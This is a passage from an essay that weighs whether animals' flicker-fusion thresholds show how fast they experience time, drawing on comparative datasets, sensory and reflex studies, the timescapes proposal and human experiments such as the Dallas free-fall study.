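The golden-mantled ground squirrel and the American red squirrel both weigh about 215 grams and are active in bright light. Their flicker-fusion thresholds come from the same publication and the same method, a retinal recording that Healy and colleagues rated as optimal. The red squirrel has more than twice the ground squirrel's metabolic rate, so the formula predicts a slightly higher threshold for it, 90 Hz against 86 Hz. The measured thresholds are 60 Hz for the red squirrel and 120 Hz for the ground squirrel.

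If thresholds were proportional to how fast animals experience time, the ground squirrel would experience it twice as fast as the red squirrel while using less than half the energy. These two species account for more than a third of the model's residual squared error. One of the measurements may be wrong. *Quantifying variation in the temporal resolution of the visual system* (Haarlem, 2025), a doctoral thesis with thresholds for 229 species, lists 103 Hz for the Eurasian red squirrel, so 60 Hz for its American relative looks low. But even if the ground squirrel and the American red squirrel both had thresholds near 100 Hz, their difference in metabolic rate would have had no apparent effect on those thresholds.

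Similarly, among the 12 mammals and birds in the 2013 dataset that are active in bright light, metabolic rates differ by a factor of ten, but metabolic rate alone accounts for only about 3% of the variation in thresholds. Twelve species are too few to rule out an effect, and the best estimate, about 10 Hz for a tenfold difference in metabolic rate, is close to the full model's 13 Hz. But an effect of that size is small compared with the other differences between species. The full model's effect may also be partly due to temperature, because mammals and birds have higher metabolic rates than cold-blooded animals and also keep their retinas warm, which speeds up the photoreceptors.

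Species that were not used to fit the model test it better. For *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016), Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues trained eight pied flycatchers to tell flickering lamps from steady ones. The birds' average threshold was 138 Hz, lower than the record of 146 Hz but higher than any in the 2013 dataset. Blue tits averaged 130 Hz and collared flycatchers 128 Hz. For a small day-active bird with the starling's metabolic rate, the formula gives 93 Hz. To reach 138 Hz, a flycatcher would have to use about 30 watts per gram at rest, some 2,500 times as much as a starling. Small size and a fast metabolism may partly explain why songbirds see so fast, but they do not explain thresholds this high.

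### From a snail to a beetle

The largest published review, *A flashing light may not be that flashy* (Lafitte, Sordello and colleagues, 2022), used stricter methods for finding and judging studies. French lighting associations requested it because they wanted to know which animals might notice the flicker of street lamps. The review includes 200 thresholds for 156 species other than humans, drawn from 4,881 search results and some further articles. Researchers had studied 133 of those species only once.

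The lowest threshold is 0.57 Hz, for the giant African land snail, which would see a light flashing once a second as steady. The highest is 300–500 Hz, for the beetle *Melanophila acuminata*, but this figure is doubtful. It comes from the beetle's heat-detecting pit organ, not its eyes, and the researchers who measured it conceded that it was not accurate. Lafitte and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the snail and the beetle mark solid limits for the animal kingdom, since nobody had challenged either figure in nearly 20 years. That is a weak reason when so few species have been studied more than once. Haarlem's thesis leaves the beetle out, and its highest threshold is 245 Hz, for a swallowtail butterfly.

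Insects averaged 151 Hz in the review and birds 89 Hz. The averages for the other well-studied groups were much lower:

| Group | Average threshold (Hz) | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 151 | 26 |
| Birds | 89 | 17 |
| Ray-finned fish | 52 | 35 |
| Reptiles | 45 | 13 |
| Mammals | 42 | 19 |
| Shrimps, crabs and their relatives | 27 | 29 |
| Sharks and rays | 27 | 12 |

These averages are weak evidence for an effect of size, because insects are small but so are many of the crustaceans in the review, and crustaceans have some of the slowest eyes. Lafitte and colleagues built a second model to test the effects of light level, body size, diet, measuring method, type of lamp, and how well each study had guarded against bias, both within and across groups. Only light level and study quality stayed in the best model. Species that live in dim light averaged 33 Hz and those in bright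 light 66 Hz. Better studies found higher thresholds, probably in part because they tried several light intensities and so were more likely to reach the true maximum.

The review does not refute Healy and colleagues on body size. The second model left out insects and crustaceans, and so most of the smallest animals, because too little information on their mass and diet was available. It sorted body mass into five broad classes and gave each taxonomic group its own baseline, so a size difference between, say, birds and sharks could count as a difference between groups. The review does show that the effect of light is strong enough to be detectable despite these choices, while an effect of size is not. It did not test metabolic rate.

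### Flying, chasing and lying in wait

In a thesis, Haarlem examined whether an animal's way of life predicts its threshold, sorting species by whether they fly, walk or live in water, and by how they get their food. Active foragers go after moving food, grazers go to food that stays put or drifts, and ambush predators wait for moving prey. The average threshold was 129 Hz for fliers, 61 Hz for land animals and 40 Hz for aquatic ones. Ambush predators averaged 32 Hz, compared with 67 Hz for active foragers and 77 Hz for grazers.

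Some of these differences overlap. Fliers, for example, may be active in brighter light. Haarlem therefore fitted a model to the logarithm of the threshold, so that each trait multiplies the threshold by a fixed factor. The baseline is 48 Hz, for an active forager in bright water. Living on land multiplies this by 1.8, and flying multiplies it by 2.9 instead. Waiting in ambush roughly halves the threshold, and dim light reduces it by 40%. The model predicts 138 Hz for a flying hunter in daylight, which matches the average Boström and colleagues found for pied flycatchers. For people, as active foragers on land, it predicts 87 Hz, which is a good deal too high.

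These traits explained 57% of the variation among the 213 species in the seven best-studied taxonomic classes. When Haarlem added 16 species from rarely studied classes, such as snails and starfish, the share fell to 18%, and differences between classes accounted for most of the rest. Body length had no significant effect in any model. Haarlem used length instead of mass because masses for many insects were unavailable. The thesis lists one butterfly as 2.68 metres long, presumably an error for 2.68 centimetres, but one species in 229 is unlikely to matter much. Haarlem did not include metabolic rate in the models.

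A selection from the thesis's list shows how far thresholds vary even among animals with similar habits:

| Species | Threshold (Hz) | Way of life |
|---|---|---|
| Giant African land snail | 0.6 | land, dim light |
| Crown-of-thorns starfish | 0.7 | water, bright light |
| Cane toad | 6.7 | land, dim light |
| Escolar (a deep-sea fish) | 9 | water, dim light |
| Jumping spider (*Maevia inclemens*) | 40 | land, bright light |
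| House sparrow | 55 | flying, bright light |
| Bumblebee | 69 | flying, bright light |
| Bull ant (*Myrmecia pyriformis*) | 73 | land, dim light |
| Blue tit | 131 | flying, bright light |
| Snapping shrimp | 160 | water, dim light |
| Bull ant (*Myrmecia croslandi*) | 189 | land, bright light |
| Honeybee | 240 | flying, bright light |

The house sparrow and the blue tit are both small songbirds, but their thresholds differ by 76 Hz. The sparrow's threshold comes from a 1944 experiment, and differences in equipment may explain part of the gap. But the honeybee's threshold is also more than three times the bumblebee's. Haarlem points out that all the fliers in the dataset are birds or insects, so it is hard to separate the effect of flight from the effects of other traits the two classes share.

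Worker ants are a useful comparison because they walk. *Physiological properties of the visual system in the Green Weaver ant* describes that species' threshold of 132 Hz as fast for a walking insect. Among bull ants, day-active species have thresholds of 142–189 Hz and night-active species 72–125 Hz. These species are closely related, similar in length and move in the same way, so the difference probably has much to do with light.

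In February 2026, Haarlem, Healy and colleagues published a larger analysis, of 237 species, in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. Trinity College Dublin announced the main results in *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026). Flying species have about twice the threshold of non-flying ones. Predators that chase fast, manoeuvrable prey have higher thresholds than species whose food is stationary or slow. Species active in bright conditions generally see faster than those in darkness or deep water. In water, smaller and more manoeuvrable species tend to see faster than larger ones.

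The result on pursuit differs from the thesis, in which active foragers and grazers had similar thresholds. But the thesis's active group included animals that only make short dashes after prey, and many of its grazers were flying insects with very fast eyes. The announcement mentions an effect of size among aquatic species, but gives no result for size in land animals or for metabolic rate.

### Autrum's hypothesis and the price of speed

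The pattern fits the physiologist Hansjochem Autrum's hypothesis, proposed in the 1950s, that the speed of an animal's retina matches its way of life. On this view, animals that must follow fast events evolve faster eyes than animals that need not. Healy and colleagues, who discussed the hypothesis in 2013, treated size and metabolism as general constraints from which a species can depart if its ecology demands it.

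For example, the peregrine falcon, which catches other birds in flight, has a threshold of 129 Hz, and Harris's hawk, which mostly eats mammals on the ground, has one of 81 Hz. Among sharks, the bonnethead, which lives over shallow, bright reefs and hunts fast prey, has a threshold of 31 Hz, and the blacknose shark, which may forage in deeper, dimmer water, has one of 18 Hz. Adaptation can also be limited to one part of the body. Blowflies warm the tissue in their heads, which speeds up their vision, and males of some fly species track females in flight with a specialized patch of retina called the love spot.

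Fast vision uses a lot of energy. Nerve cells and photoreceptors signal by letting charged particles cross their membranes, and they use energy to pump the particles back. Faster signals generally need larger flows and so more pumping. Natural selection should therefore favour a slower eye in animals that cannot react to brief events or seldom meet any. A fast eye also captures too few photons in dim light.

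An animal can also make up for slow vision by how it behaves. The tiger beetle *Cicindela hudsoni* lives about as fast as an insect can, but its visual system is relatively slow. It chases its prey so fast that its eyes cannot track it, so it has to run in bursts, stopping to find the target again before it sets off.

Under Autrum's hypothesis, the correlation with metabolic rate has at least two possible explanations. A high metabolic rate may supply the energy that fast vision requires, or active animals may need both a high metabolic rate and fast vision. Neither explanation requires a faster metabolism to speed up the whole nervous system, and comparisons between species cannot show which is correct. The comparisons do suggest that a threshold is largely an adaptation to particular visual tasks. Whether selection for faster vision also speeds up the rest of the brain is a separate question.

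Healy and colleagues were mainly interested in ecological consequences. For instance, a small animal might signal to its own kind with flicker too fast for a larger predator to see. This could work however either animal experiences time, because it requires only that the small animal's species can see faster flicker than the predator can.

### Claims about time itself

The public announcements went further. Trinity College Dublin said in its 2026 announcement that animals "experience time itself at dramatically different speeds", and that insects and birds able to detect more than 200 flashes a second are "effectively experiencing a slower-moving world". In the University of Galway's *Fast-paced lives demand faster vision*, Healy says that the escolar sees fewer than ten "frames" a second and that the world probably passes in a blur for such species.

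Blur is a reasonable guess, but "frames" is not, because a flicker threshold is not a frame rate. The researchers gathered flicker thresholds and compared them with habitats and habits, but they did not measure how long anything seemed to an animal to last. Most thresholds of this kind come from electrical recordings rather than behaviour, including 153 of the 200 in the 2022 review. Most of those recordings were of the retina, which can follow a flicker that the animal does not see.

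Press reports have described the effect in opposite directions. After the 2013 study, Scientific American's *Small Animals Live in a Slow-Motion World* reported that events seem to unfold more slowly to animals with high thresholds. When Healy presented an early analysis of 138 species in 2022, Popular Science ran the headline *Time passes faster for smaller, quicker animals*. Both headlines describe the same finding, that small, quick animals tend to have high thresholds. Perhaps one means that the world looks slow to the animal and the other that the animal's own processing is fast, but the thresholds do not favor either reading. Nature World News (2026) reported that the new study had proved a tight correlation between time perception and "metabolic pace", a result that neither university had announced.

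The 2013 paper was more careful than the headlines, but it also moves from "temporal resolution" to "time perception". Its lead author, Kevin Healy, did the same in Trinity College Dublin's *Time is in the eye of the beholder*, where he spoke of the ability to perceive time on very small scales. Taken literally, that phrase fairly describes temporal resolution. An animal with a high threshold can detect briefer changes, but a second may not seem any longer to it. To connect resolution with the passage of time, Healy and colleagues cited one experiment on people, in which Hagura and colleagues found that time seemed to slow down while a person prepared to act. That is a change within one person from one moment to the next, whereas the paper's own data are differences between species' maximum thresholds.

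## Whether a fast eye means a fast brain

If a flicker threshold is largely an adaptation to particular visual tasks, it is weak evidence of how an animal experiences time unless selection for a fast eye also speeds up the rest of the brain. In the Rethink Priorities study, Schukraft gives a reason why it might, then offers an explanation of fast vision that doesn't require the rest of the brain to speed up.

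### Why a fast eye might need a fast mind

Fast vision uses energy, so it should evolve only where the benefit outweighs the energy used. According to Schukraft, this requires that fast-moving things or quick events affect the animal's survival or breeding, and that the animal can do something useful with the extra information. If the useful action takes a conscious decision, faster vision helps little unless the animal can decide in time, so selection should favour faster conscious processing alongside faster sight. Quick deliberation is also more useful to an animal that has fresh information to deliberate about. The two abilities could therefore evolve together because each makes the other more useful, even if neither causes the other.

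His example is the golden-mantled ground squirrel, which has a threshold of 120 Hz. A squirrel that spots a predator has to judge whether the predator has seen it, whether it can reach the burrow, and whether to raise the alarm. Ground squirrels vary their alarm calls with the type of predator and its location, and some of the calls are ultrasonic, too high for the predator to hear. A squirrel that experienced more time in which to choose would presumably choose better and live longer.

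Bartosz Jura, a biocybernetics researcher whom Rethink Priorities quotes, makes a similar argument. How long a visual percept lasts seems to be tuned to each species' way of life, so the durations of other contents of consciousness probably are too, and each kind should last about as long as the gaps between the events that matter to the animal. Jura limits the argument to animals that rely mainly on sight and that we have independent reason to think are conscious. Schukraft likewise expects the threshold to be informative only among day-active mammals and birds that depend on vision. That restriction still allows a comparison between the flycatcher and a person but excludes the honeybee, whose threshold is among the highest recorded, at about 200 Hz in Schukraft's list and 240 Hz in Haarlem's.

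The squirrel example depends on faster thinking and very little on faster sight. One cycle of flicker lasts 8 milliseconds at 120 Hz and 17 milliseconds at 60 Hz, and a hawk diving at 30 metres a second covers about 25 centimetres in the difference. If the squirrel needs a few hundred milliseconds to choose, a brain that ran twice as fast would help it far more than faster sight would, but that is equally true of a squirrel with slow eyes. American red squirrels, whose measured threshold is 60 Hz, also have to decide what to do about hawks. The need for quick decisions may well be a reason for some animals to have fast minds, but it is a weak reason to expect that animals with higher flicker thresholds have faster minds.

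### Fast eyes for fast reflexes

Tsetse flies have a flicker-fusion threshold about 2.4 times that of humans, and higher than that of ground squirrels. Schukraft thinks the flies' behaviour is probably much more rigid than a squirrel's. If so, a tsetse fly would gain nothing from experiencing more time in which to deliberate, though it would gain from seeing a change sooner and reacting by reflex.

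Many of the quickest actions in nature seem not to depend on conscious experience. A hovering hummingbird constantly corrects its position using the drift of the scene across its eyes, probably without awareness. The human balance system similarly makes many small adjustments as a person carries laundry upstairs. Flies follow simple built-in rules when they decide what to pursue. People who touch a hot stove pull the hand away before they feel any pain because the spinal cord triggers the withdrawal, so the speed of the reflex is not evidence of how quickly they feel the pain.

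A high threshold may reflect a fast mind or only selection for fast vision. If selection can produce 140 Hz vision in the tsetse fly, which hardly deliberates, then the squirrel's 120 Hz threshold is weaker evidence of a fast mind, because deliberation isn't needed to explain it. The squirrel may still have a fast mind, but evidence for that would have to come from its behaviour.

The energy that fast processing uses also counts against the evolutionary argument. Schukraft needs this energy use to be high, because otherwise every animal would have fast processing and the differences between species would need another explanation. But if it is high, selection should speed up only the circuits where the benefit outweighs the energy used. The energy demands are large even within one kind of cell. *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?*, by Tomasik, cites measurements by Niven,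 Anderson and Laughlin showing that the energy used per bit of information varied about tenfold among the photoreceptors of four fly species. An animal that uses this much energy for fast vision has good reason not to process everything else as fast.

A defender of the argument can reply that the rest of the brain has to keep up with the eyes. Tomasik, who writes on the reduction of suffering, finds this plausible to some extent, but he also compares the brain to a web server, which can handle more requests per second by working on several at once, without completing any one of them sooner. A brain could likewise cope with a faster eye by using more neurons in parallel, or by discarding most of the detail once the reflexes have used it. Tomasik speculates that larger animals have slower eyes because they do more work on each batch of visual information, in which case a slow eye might go with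 a brain that computes more.

Jura's own account of timing also makes a uniform speed-up harder to defend. *A Mechanism of Synaptic Clock Underlying Subjective Time Perception* (2019) describes the prevailing view that the brain has no central clock. Many regions keep time with their own mechanisms, and different regions handle intervals shorter and longer than a second. Evolution could in principle speed up all of these systems together, but it would have to change many mechanisms.

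### The other senses

If the flicker threshold reflected a general speed of processing, a species' other senses should have similar limits, and species with faster sight should also have faster hearing and touch.

The most encouraging evidence comes from temporal-order thresholds in people. This threshold is the shortest interval between two events, such as two clicks or two taps on the skin, at which a person can say which came first. The psychologists Ira Hirsh and Carl Sherrick found in 1961 that it was about 20 milliseconds for hearing, sight and touch. Other methods give values up to about 40 milliseconds, and Rethink Priorities cites two later reviews that also report similar values across the senses. (People can order two neighbouring lines shown only 3 milliseconds apart, probably because the pair looks like a single moving line.) Like Brecher's finding that the human moment lasts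 an eighteenth of a second in each sense, these results suggest that all the senses share a limit somewhere in the brain.

But this shared limit is not the flicker threshold, and other tests give very different values:

| What a person has to detect | Shortest interval | Number of such intervals in a second |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two separate events came first | 20–40 ms | 25–50 |
| Flicker in a bright light | 17 ms per cycle | 60 |
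| A silent gap in a noise | 2–3 ms | 330–500 |
| Which ear a sound reached first | about 0.01 ms | 100,000 |

People can judge where a sound comes from using a difference of a hundredth of a millisecond between its arrival at each ear, but they do not hear two arrivals or have 100,000 moments of experience a second. The sense organs explain much of the difference in timing precision between the senses. In the ear, sound pulls open the channels that start the electrical signal within microseconds, while a photoreceptor must first go through a chain of chemical reactions. Hearing is therefore more precise in time than sight, even though both depend on the same brain.

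Comparing species is harder, because two species can differ on one auditory test and not on another. Songbirds are the strongest case for a general speed-up. Their vision is very fast, and Robert Dooling and colleagues found that birds such as zebra finches and canaries could detect changes in the fine structure of sounds over intervals two to three times shorter than people can. That is close to the ratio between a blue tit's flicker threshold and ours. But songbirds need a silence of about 2 to 3 milliseconds to detect a gap in a sound, the same as people. This is true even of starlings, whose flicker threshold is 100 Hz.

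Rats, like people, can detect gaps of 2 to 3 milliseconds in sound, but their flicker threshold is 39 Hz, about two-thirds of ours. How they compare with people therefore depends on which sense is tested. Rats find their way largely by touch, sweeping their whiskers back and forth several times a second, and have less use for fast sight.

Bats that hunt by echolocation are a more extreme case. As a bat closes on an insect, it may call more than 150 times a second, and it needs to hear the echo of each call. In experiments by James Simmons, bats chose the nearer of two targets whose distances differed by little more than a centimetre, which changes the echo's delay by less than a tenth of a millisecond. A low flicker threshold in such an animal would be very poor evidence of a slow brain. Schukraft accepts this. He thinks a faster rate of experience would be useful in whichever sense an animal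 depends on, so he expects the threshold to mislead us about bats, and also about rats and guinea pigs, which rely on smell.

If we choose the relevant sense separately for each species, though, we lose the common scale that made flicker thresholds attractive. A bat's echo timing and a flycatcher's flicker threshold are both very fine, but we can't convert one into the other. As further evidence for a general speed, Schukraft reports that crustaceans tend to have slow sight and smell, while insects have fast sight and smell. He also says he knows of no large, systematic study of whether species that are fast in one sense are fast in others. Until someone does one, the evidence is mostly individual cases, which point both ways.

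### Warm eyes and warm brains

Swordfish seem at first to show that evolution can speed up the eye alone. They hunt in deep, cold water, which would slow an ordinary fish's retina. One of their eye muscles does little to move the eye and produces heat instead. Kerstin Fritsches, Richard Brill and Eric Warrant reported in 2005 that warming the retina greatly improves its temporal resolution. Depending on the depth of the dive, a swordfish can have more than ten times the temporal resolution of a fish whose eyes are as cold as the water.

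Tomasik uses swordfish and blowflies that warm their heads to argue that a threshold can rise without a change in the whole brain. Neither example clearly supports this. The swordfish's heater, which Frank Carey described in 1982 as a brain heater, keeps both the brain and the eyes about 10 to 15 °C warmer than the sea. A blowfly that warms its head presumably warms its brain too. Warm nerve cells signal faster than cold ones, so these animals may well have faster brains, and someone who believes in a general speed-up could cite them as support.

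However, warming probably speeds up the swordfish's eye more than the rest of its brain. The retina becomes ten times as fast over 15 °C, which is more than fourfold for every 10 °C. Most biological processes, including those in amphibian photoreceptors, speed up two- to threefold over 10 °C. If the rest of the swordfish's brain does the same, 15 °C would make it roughly three to five times as fast, about half the gain in the eye or less. Measuring how the swordfish's brain responds to warming would give much better evidence than this rough estimate.

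Better examples of eye speed varying on its own come from differences within one animal, such as the love spot in male flies' eyes and the unequal front eyes of the crab spider. In each case, the fast and slow parts send signals to the same brain, at the same temperature.

### How fast whole animals react

Another way to test the idea is to leave the senses aside and measure how long an animal takes to respond.

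Assassin flies catch other insects in mid-air. Samuel Fabian, Paloma Gonzalez-Bellido and colleagues filmed one species, *Holcocephala fusca*, and an unrelated hunter called the killer fly, and showed in 2018 that a simple rule explains the flight paths of both. The fly turns at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the prey is rotating, which lets it intercept the prey without calculating where they will meet. Assassin flies responded to a change in the line of sight in a little under 30 milliseconds, and killer flies in a little under 20. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on.

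By this measure flies are about seven to ten times as fast as people, whereas the average insect threshold in the 2022 review is only 2.5 times ours. Part of the flies' advantage in this measure may arise because pressing a button when a light comes on is a deliberate act, while the fly's turn looks like a reflex. Distance also matters, since a fly's signals travel millimetres and a person's travel about a metre. The tiger beetle runs too fast for its own vision to keep up, which shows that even a hunting insect can move fast without having equally fast vision.

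In 2018, Heather More and Max Donelan estimated how the delay in the fastest reflex mammals use in walking and running changes with body size. They added up six delays, from when the muscle's stretch is sensed to when the muscle produces force in response. The total is proportional to body mass to the power 0.21, so the largest land mammals have delays about 17 times as long as the smallest. The table applies this rule to six of the mammals whose thresholds Healy and colleagues collected. Both columns of speeds are relative to people.

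| Species | Body mass | Reflex speed, from body mass | Flicker threshold, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 67 kg | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 14 kg | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Domestic cat | 3.1 kg | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Brown rat | 237 g | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 216 g | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| American red squirrel | 215 g | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The dog's two figures nearly match, but the rat's point in opposite directions. The three rodents should have almost identical reflexes, yet their thresholds range from 39 to 120 Hz. Cats and rats are active in dim light, which lowers their thresholds but should not slow their reflexes.

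The rule for reflexes does not measure the speed of thought either. Reflex delay increases with body size mostly because larger mammals have longer nerves and slower muscles. More and Donelan treated the delay at a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to the next, as the same in mammals of every size. If that is right, we don't need to suppose that a small mammal's nerve cells compute faster to explain why it reacts sooner.

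Tomasik cites one estimate that bears more directly on the brain. It multiplies how often neurons fire by how often each firing releases a chemical signal, and the product is proportional to brain size raised to the power −0.15. A brain 1,000 times as large as another would then have about a third of the activity per connection. This fits the idea that small brains run somewhat faster, although the author inferred it from the brain's energy use. In another study Tomasik cites, each neuron's energy budget was the same whatever the size of the brain, which suggests a smaller difference or none. Either way, brain size is a poor guide to the flicker threshold. The ground squirrel and the red squirrel have nearly the same body weight, and their brains are unlikely to differ enough to explain the twofold difference in their thresholds.

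### Timescapes

Singhal, Birch and Seth propose taking several measurements instead of searching for one speed. Their article, "Timescapes of non-human experience", appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in June 2026, according to LSE. A timescape is the characteristic way a species organises, integrates and revises what it perceives over time. According to The Debrief, they consider flicker thresholds "uninformative about the temporal regularities" on which perception relies, even in people.

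Their complaint that these thresholds capture only the retina's sensitivity is too strong for thresholds measured from behaviour, because activity in the human brain can follow flicker that the person does not see. The better reason to add other measures is that perception depends on spans much longer than one cycle of flicker. The illusions that Singhal and colleagues want to use typically work over 100 to 450 milliseconds in people, while one cycle at 60 Hz lasts 17 milliseconds.

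Illusions are useful because an animal can show that it sees one without describing it, and because each kind of illusion appears only at certain timings. For example, when two stationary lights flash one after the other, people see one light move. The later flash changes how they perceive the earlier one, so the range of delays that produces the illusion measures how long the brain keeps revising a percept. Rambler's *Ученые придумали, как с помощью оптических иллюзий измерить восприятие времени животных*, a Russian news report on the article, gives the range as 80 to 150 milliseconds in people and 250 to 430 in mice.

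The attentional blink, the failure to notice a second target that appears soon after a first, is a measure of attention. According to the same report, it occurs 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first target in people and 300 to 700 in macaques. Singhal and colleagues suggest using motion dazzle to measure how an animal synchronises signals. In motion dazzle, the bold stripes of a fleeing animal confuse its pursuer because the visual system processes light and dark areas at different speeds. The two remaining measures are persistence, how long a percept lasts after its cause ends, and stability, how long a percept holds before it switches.

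The mouse is a problem for von Baer's idea that small animals with fast pulses live through more in a second. Its pulse is several times faster than ours, but its window for apparent motion is about three times as long. Its flicker threshold is also lower than ours, so the flicker threshold and the illusion agree, but neither fits what its body size would predict. In starlings, the flicker threshold also agrees with an illusion, this time in hearing. When a burst of noise interrupts a familiar call, people and some animals hear the call as continuous, and Dagens' *Why animals may experience time differently than humans* reports that starlings and squirrels do this over shorter interruptions than people do.

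The evidence from monkeys is mixed. When a light flashes exactly beside a moving object, people see the flash lag behind. Monkeys see a smaller lag, which might suggest faster processing, but the macaque's attentional blink is longer than ours, which suggests slower processing. If both results hold up, there is no single answer to whether monkeys are faster or slower than people. Rambler reports that Singhal and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for mice and macaques. They think these animals' brains assemble and update their picture of the world at a different rhythm from ours, not simply faster or slower.

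These comparisons need caution because they combine experiments on different species with different equipment. The delays that produce apparent motion depend on the brightness and spacing of the flashes, so a threefold difference between a mouse and a person would mean little unless their displays were matched. An animal might also respond to an illusion, as it might to flicker, without consciously experiencing it. How timescapes vary across the senses remains an open question, as *Time May Move Differently Through Animal Minds* notes.

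The proposal makes the idea of a general processing speed testable. Researchers could measure the five windows and the flicker threshold in the same animals, in enough species to compare. If all six rose and fell together, a general speed would be the natural explanation, and the flicker threshold would be an easy way to estimate it. If they varied independently, as the monkey results suggest they might, a species' flicker threshold would be evidence about its eyes and visual reflexes, and researchers would have to measure the rest of its brain separately.

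## Whether flicker thresholds and felt duration move together in people

People can report how fast time seems to pass while researchers measure their flicker thresholds. Other animals can't give such reports, so only people allow a direct test of whether the threshold and felt time change together. On Mogensen's working definition, the question is whether a person's threshold rises when time seems to her to slow down.

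Some researchers have made time seem longer to people and tested whether they could then detect faster changes, or saw flicker as slower. Others have shown people a flickering light and asked how long it seemed to last.

### A fall of 31 metres

People who survive accidents often say that the world went into slow motion. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) reasoned in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* that if this is literally true, survivors should see more during those seconds, just as a slow-motion film of a hummingbird shows wingbeats that an ordinary film misses.

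To test this, they built a device that straps to the forearm like a watch and shows a two-digit number in small lights. The number alternates with its negative, in which the lit and dark areas change places. Anyone can read the number when the images alternate slowly, but when they alternate fast, they blend into an even glow. Reading it depends on the same ability to keep successive images apart that a flicker threshold measures, but the wearer also has to recognise digits, so the two measures are not quite the same.

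The researchers first measured the limits of 20 people on the ground, shortening the period of the alternation by 6 milliseconds at a time until the person failed three times in a row. The limit averaged 47 milliseconds for the 13 people tested by day and 33 milliseconds for the seven tested at night, or about 21 and 30 alternations a second. Each person then rode a platform up an amusement-park tower in Dallas, fell backwards for 31 metres, and landed in a net after 2.49 seconds. During the fall, the device alternated with a period 6 milliseconds shorter than the wearer's limit.

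Seven participants also used a stopwatch to estimate how long their fall lasted. Before their turn, after watching someone else, they imagined their own fall and pressed the button at its start and end. Afterwards they did the same from memory. The average estimate rose 36%, from 2.17 to 2.96 seconds. The paper's summary says that people judged their own fall to be 36% longer than other people's, but both estimates were of their own fall. The first estimate was 13% below the true duration and the second was 19% above it, so a good part of the 36% comes from the low first estimate.

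Stetson and colleagues calculated that the participants would have scored about 79% on reading the digits if their vision had sped up by 36%. The participants scored far lower, and no better than people who took the same test on the ground. The researchers concluded that duration judgements can lengthen without any gain in temporal resolution, and suspected that the lengthening happens in memory.

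The experiment is good evidence against a 36% gain but weaker evidence against a small one. An average daytime participant needed a gain of about 14% to bring the display back to her limit, and an average night-time participant needed about 22%, so a 10% gain might have gone unnoticed.

### Whether the fall felt slow

The philosopher Valtteri Arstila thinks the experiment did not test what it was meant to test. In *Time slows down during accidents* (2012), he points out that Stetson and colleagues did not report asking the participants whether time had slowed down. Schukraft makes the same complaint. The participants did say that the fall had "seemed to take a very long time", but a fall can seem long without seeming to happen in slow motion.

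There are also reasons to doubt that the fall felt slow. Arstila relies on two surveys by Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti of people who had survived life-threatening danger. In the first, 75% of 85 people reported that time had slowed, and in the second, 72% of 101 people did. In the first survey, 80% of those who had believed they were about to die reported slowing, compared with 65% of the rest. Noyes and Kletti thought that the danger also had to be sudden. The participants in Dallas had volunteered for the drop, and the seven who timed it had just watched someone else land safely.

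Arstila offers two other explanations for the longer estimates. People who have not yet done a task tend to underestimate how long it will take, which would lower the first estimate. People also give shorter estimates when they imagine a clock farther away, and these participants had just watched a fall from a distance.

Arstila's most important objection is that the experiment measured the wrong kind of speed. He uses Holcombe's distinction between fast limits in human vision, around 50 milliseconds, and slow limits, around 200 milliseconds. The fast limits, which include the flicker threshold, belong to early visual processing, while the slow ones belong to later processes such as recognising words. In an accident, everything seems to slow, including sounds, so Arstila sees no reason to expect a change in early vision. If early vision alone sped up, he argues, people would receive more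 images than they could take in, and the world would seem to rush past, like an action film with very quick cuts.

If Arstila is right, the fall experiment does not disprove the survivors' reports. But his argument also undermines the flicker threshold as evidence about felt time, since he holds that time can seem to slow dramatically while a person's threshold stays the same. He attributes the slowing to faster thinking, and we can learn little about the speed of thought from a flycatcher's eye.

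Stetson and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the retina does not set the limit on the human flicker threshold, because ganglion cells in cats follow flicker at 95 to 120 Hz and many drugs change the human threshold. This is hard to reconcile with Donner's view that human sensitivity to fast changes closely follows the output of the retina. If Donner is right, fear could hardly raise the ordinary flicker threshold, since it would have to speed up the cones. The digit task is a somewhat better test than the ordinary threshold would have been. People failed it at only 21 to 30 alternations a second, and in good light the human retina can pass on faster changes than that, so a faster brain might have done better.

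### An unexpected picture

In *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration*, Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007) showed six people series of nine pictures. Each series repeated one photograph, except for a single surprising picture late in the sequence. The repeated pictures stayed up for half a second each and the surprising one for between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds. All six people judged the surprising picture to have lasted longer than it did, by 12% on average.

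If time as a whole had slowed by 12%, sounds and flicker in the same half-second should have slowed too. The researchers played a 391 Hz beep with each repeated picture and a slightly higher or lower beep with the odd one. A 391 Hz beep slowed by 12% would sound like one of about 349 Hz, two semitones lower. Six people compared the beeps and heard no such drop. In another test, the repeated pictures flickered at 10 Hz and the odd one at some rate between 6.25 and 25 Hz. Again, six people judged the rates accurately. The odd picture seemed to last longer, but its flicker did not look slower.

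Pariyadath and Eagleman conclude that subjective time is not a single thing that speeds up or slows down, but their tests were not very demanding. They concede that the results might seem obvious, because the inner ear determines pitch and early visual mechanisms register flicker rate, so a change later in the brain could leave both unchanged. The groups were small, and participants did not judge duration during the pitch and flicker tests, although they typically volunteered that the odd picture seemed longer. The flicker test measured how fast a plainly visible flicker looked, not a flicker threshold.

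It is also unclear whether time slowed for the odd picture. The repeated pictures may instead have seemed short, because the brain responds less to what it expects. Pariyadath and Eagleman found that the first of several pictures seemed longer than the others when they were all the same but not when they were all different. Replacing the odd picture with a frightening one, such as a shark or a pointed gun, did not make it seem any longer. *The perceived duration of expected events* reports that later research has raised doubts about how generally predictability shortens perceived duration. Whichever explanation is right, a picture that seems long only compared with the others is a poor model of an animal that has more felt time all day.

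### Getting ready to reach

The best evidence for a link comes from people who are about to move. Tennis and baseball players say the ball seems to slow down before they hit it. Hagura, Kanai and colleagues (2012), in *Ready steady slow*, ran five experiments with 56 people to test whether preparing an action changes perception.

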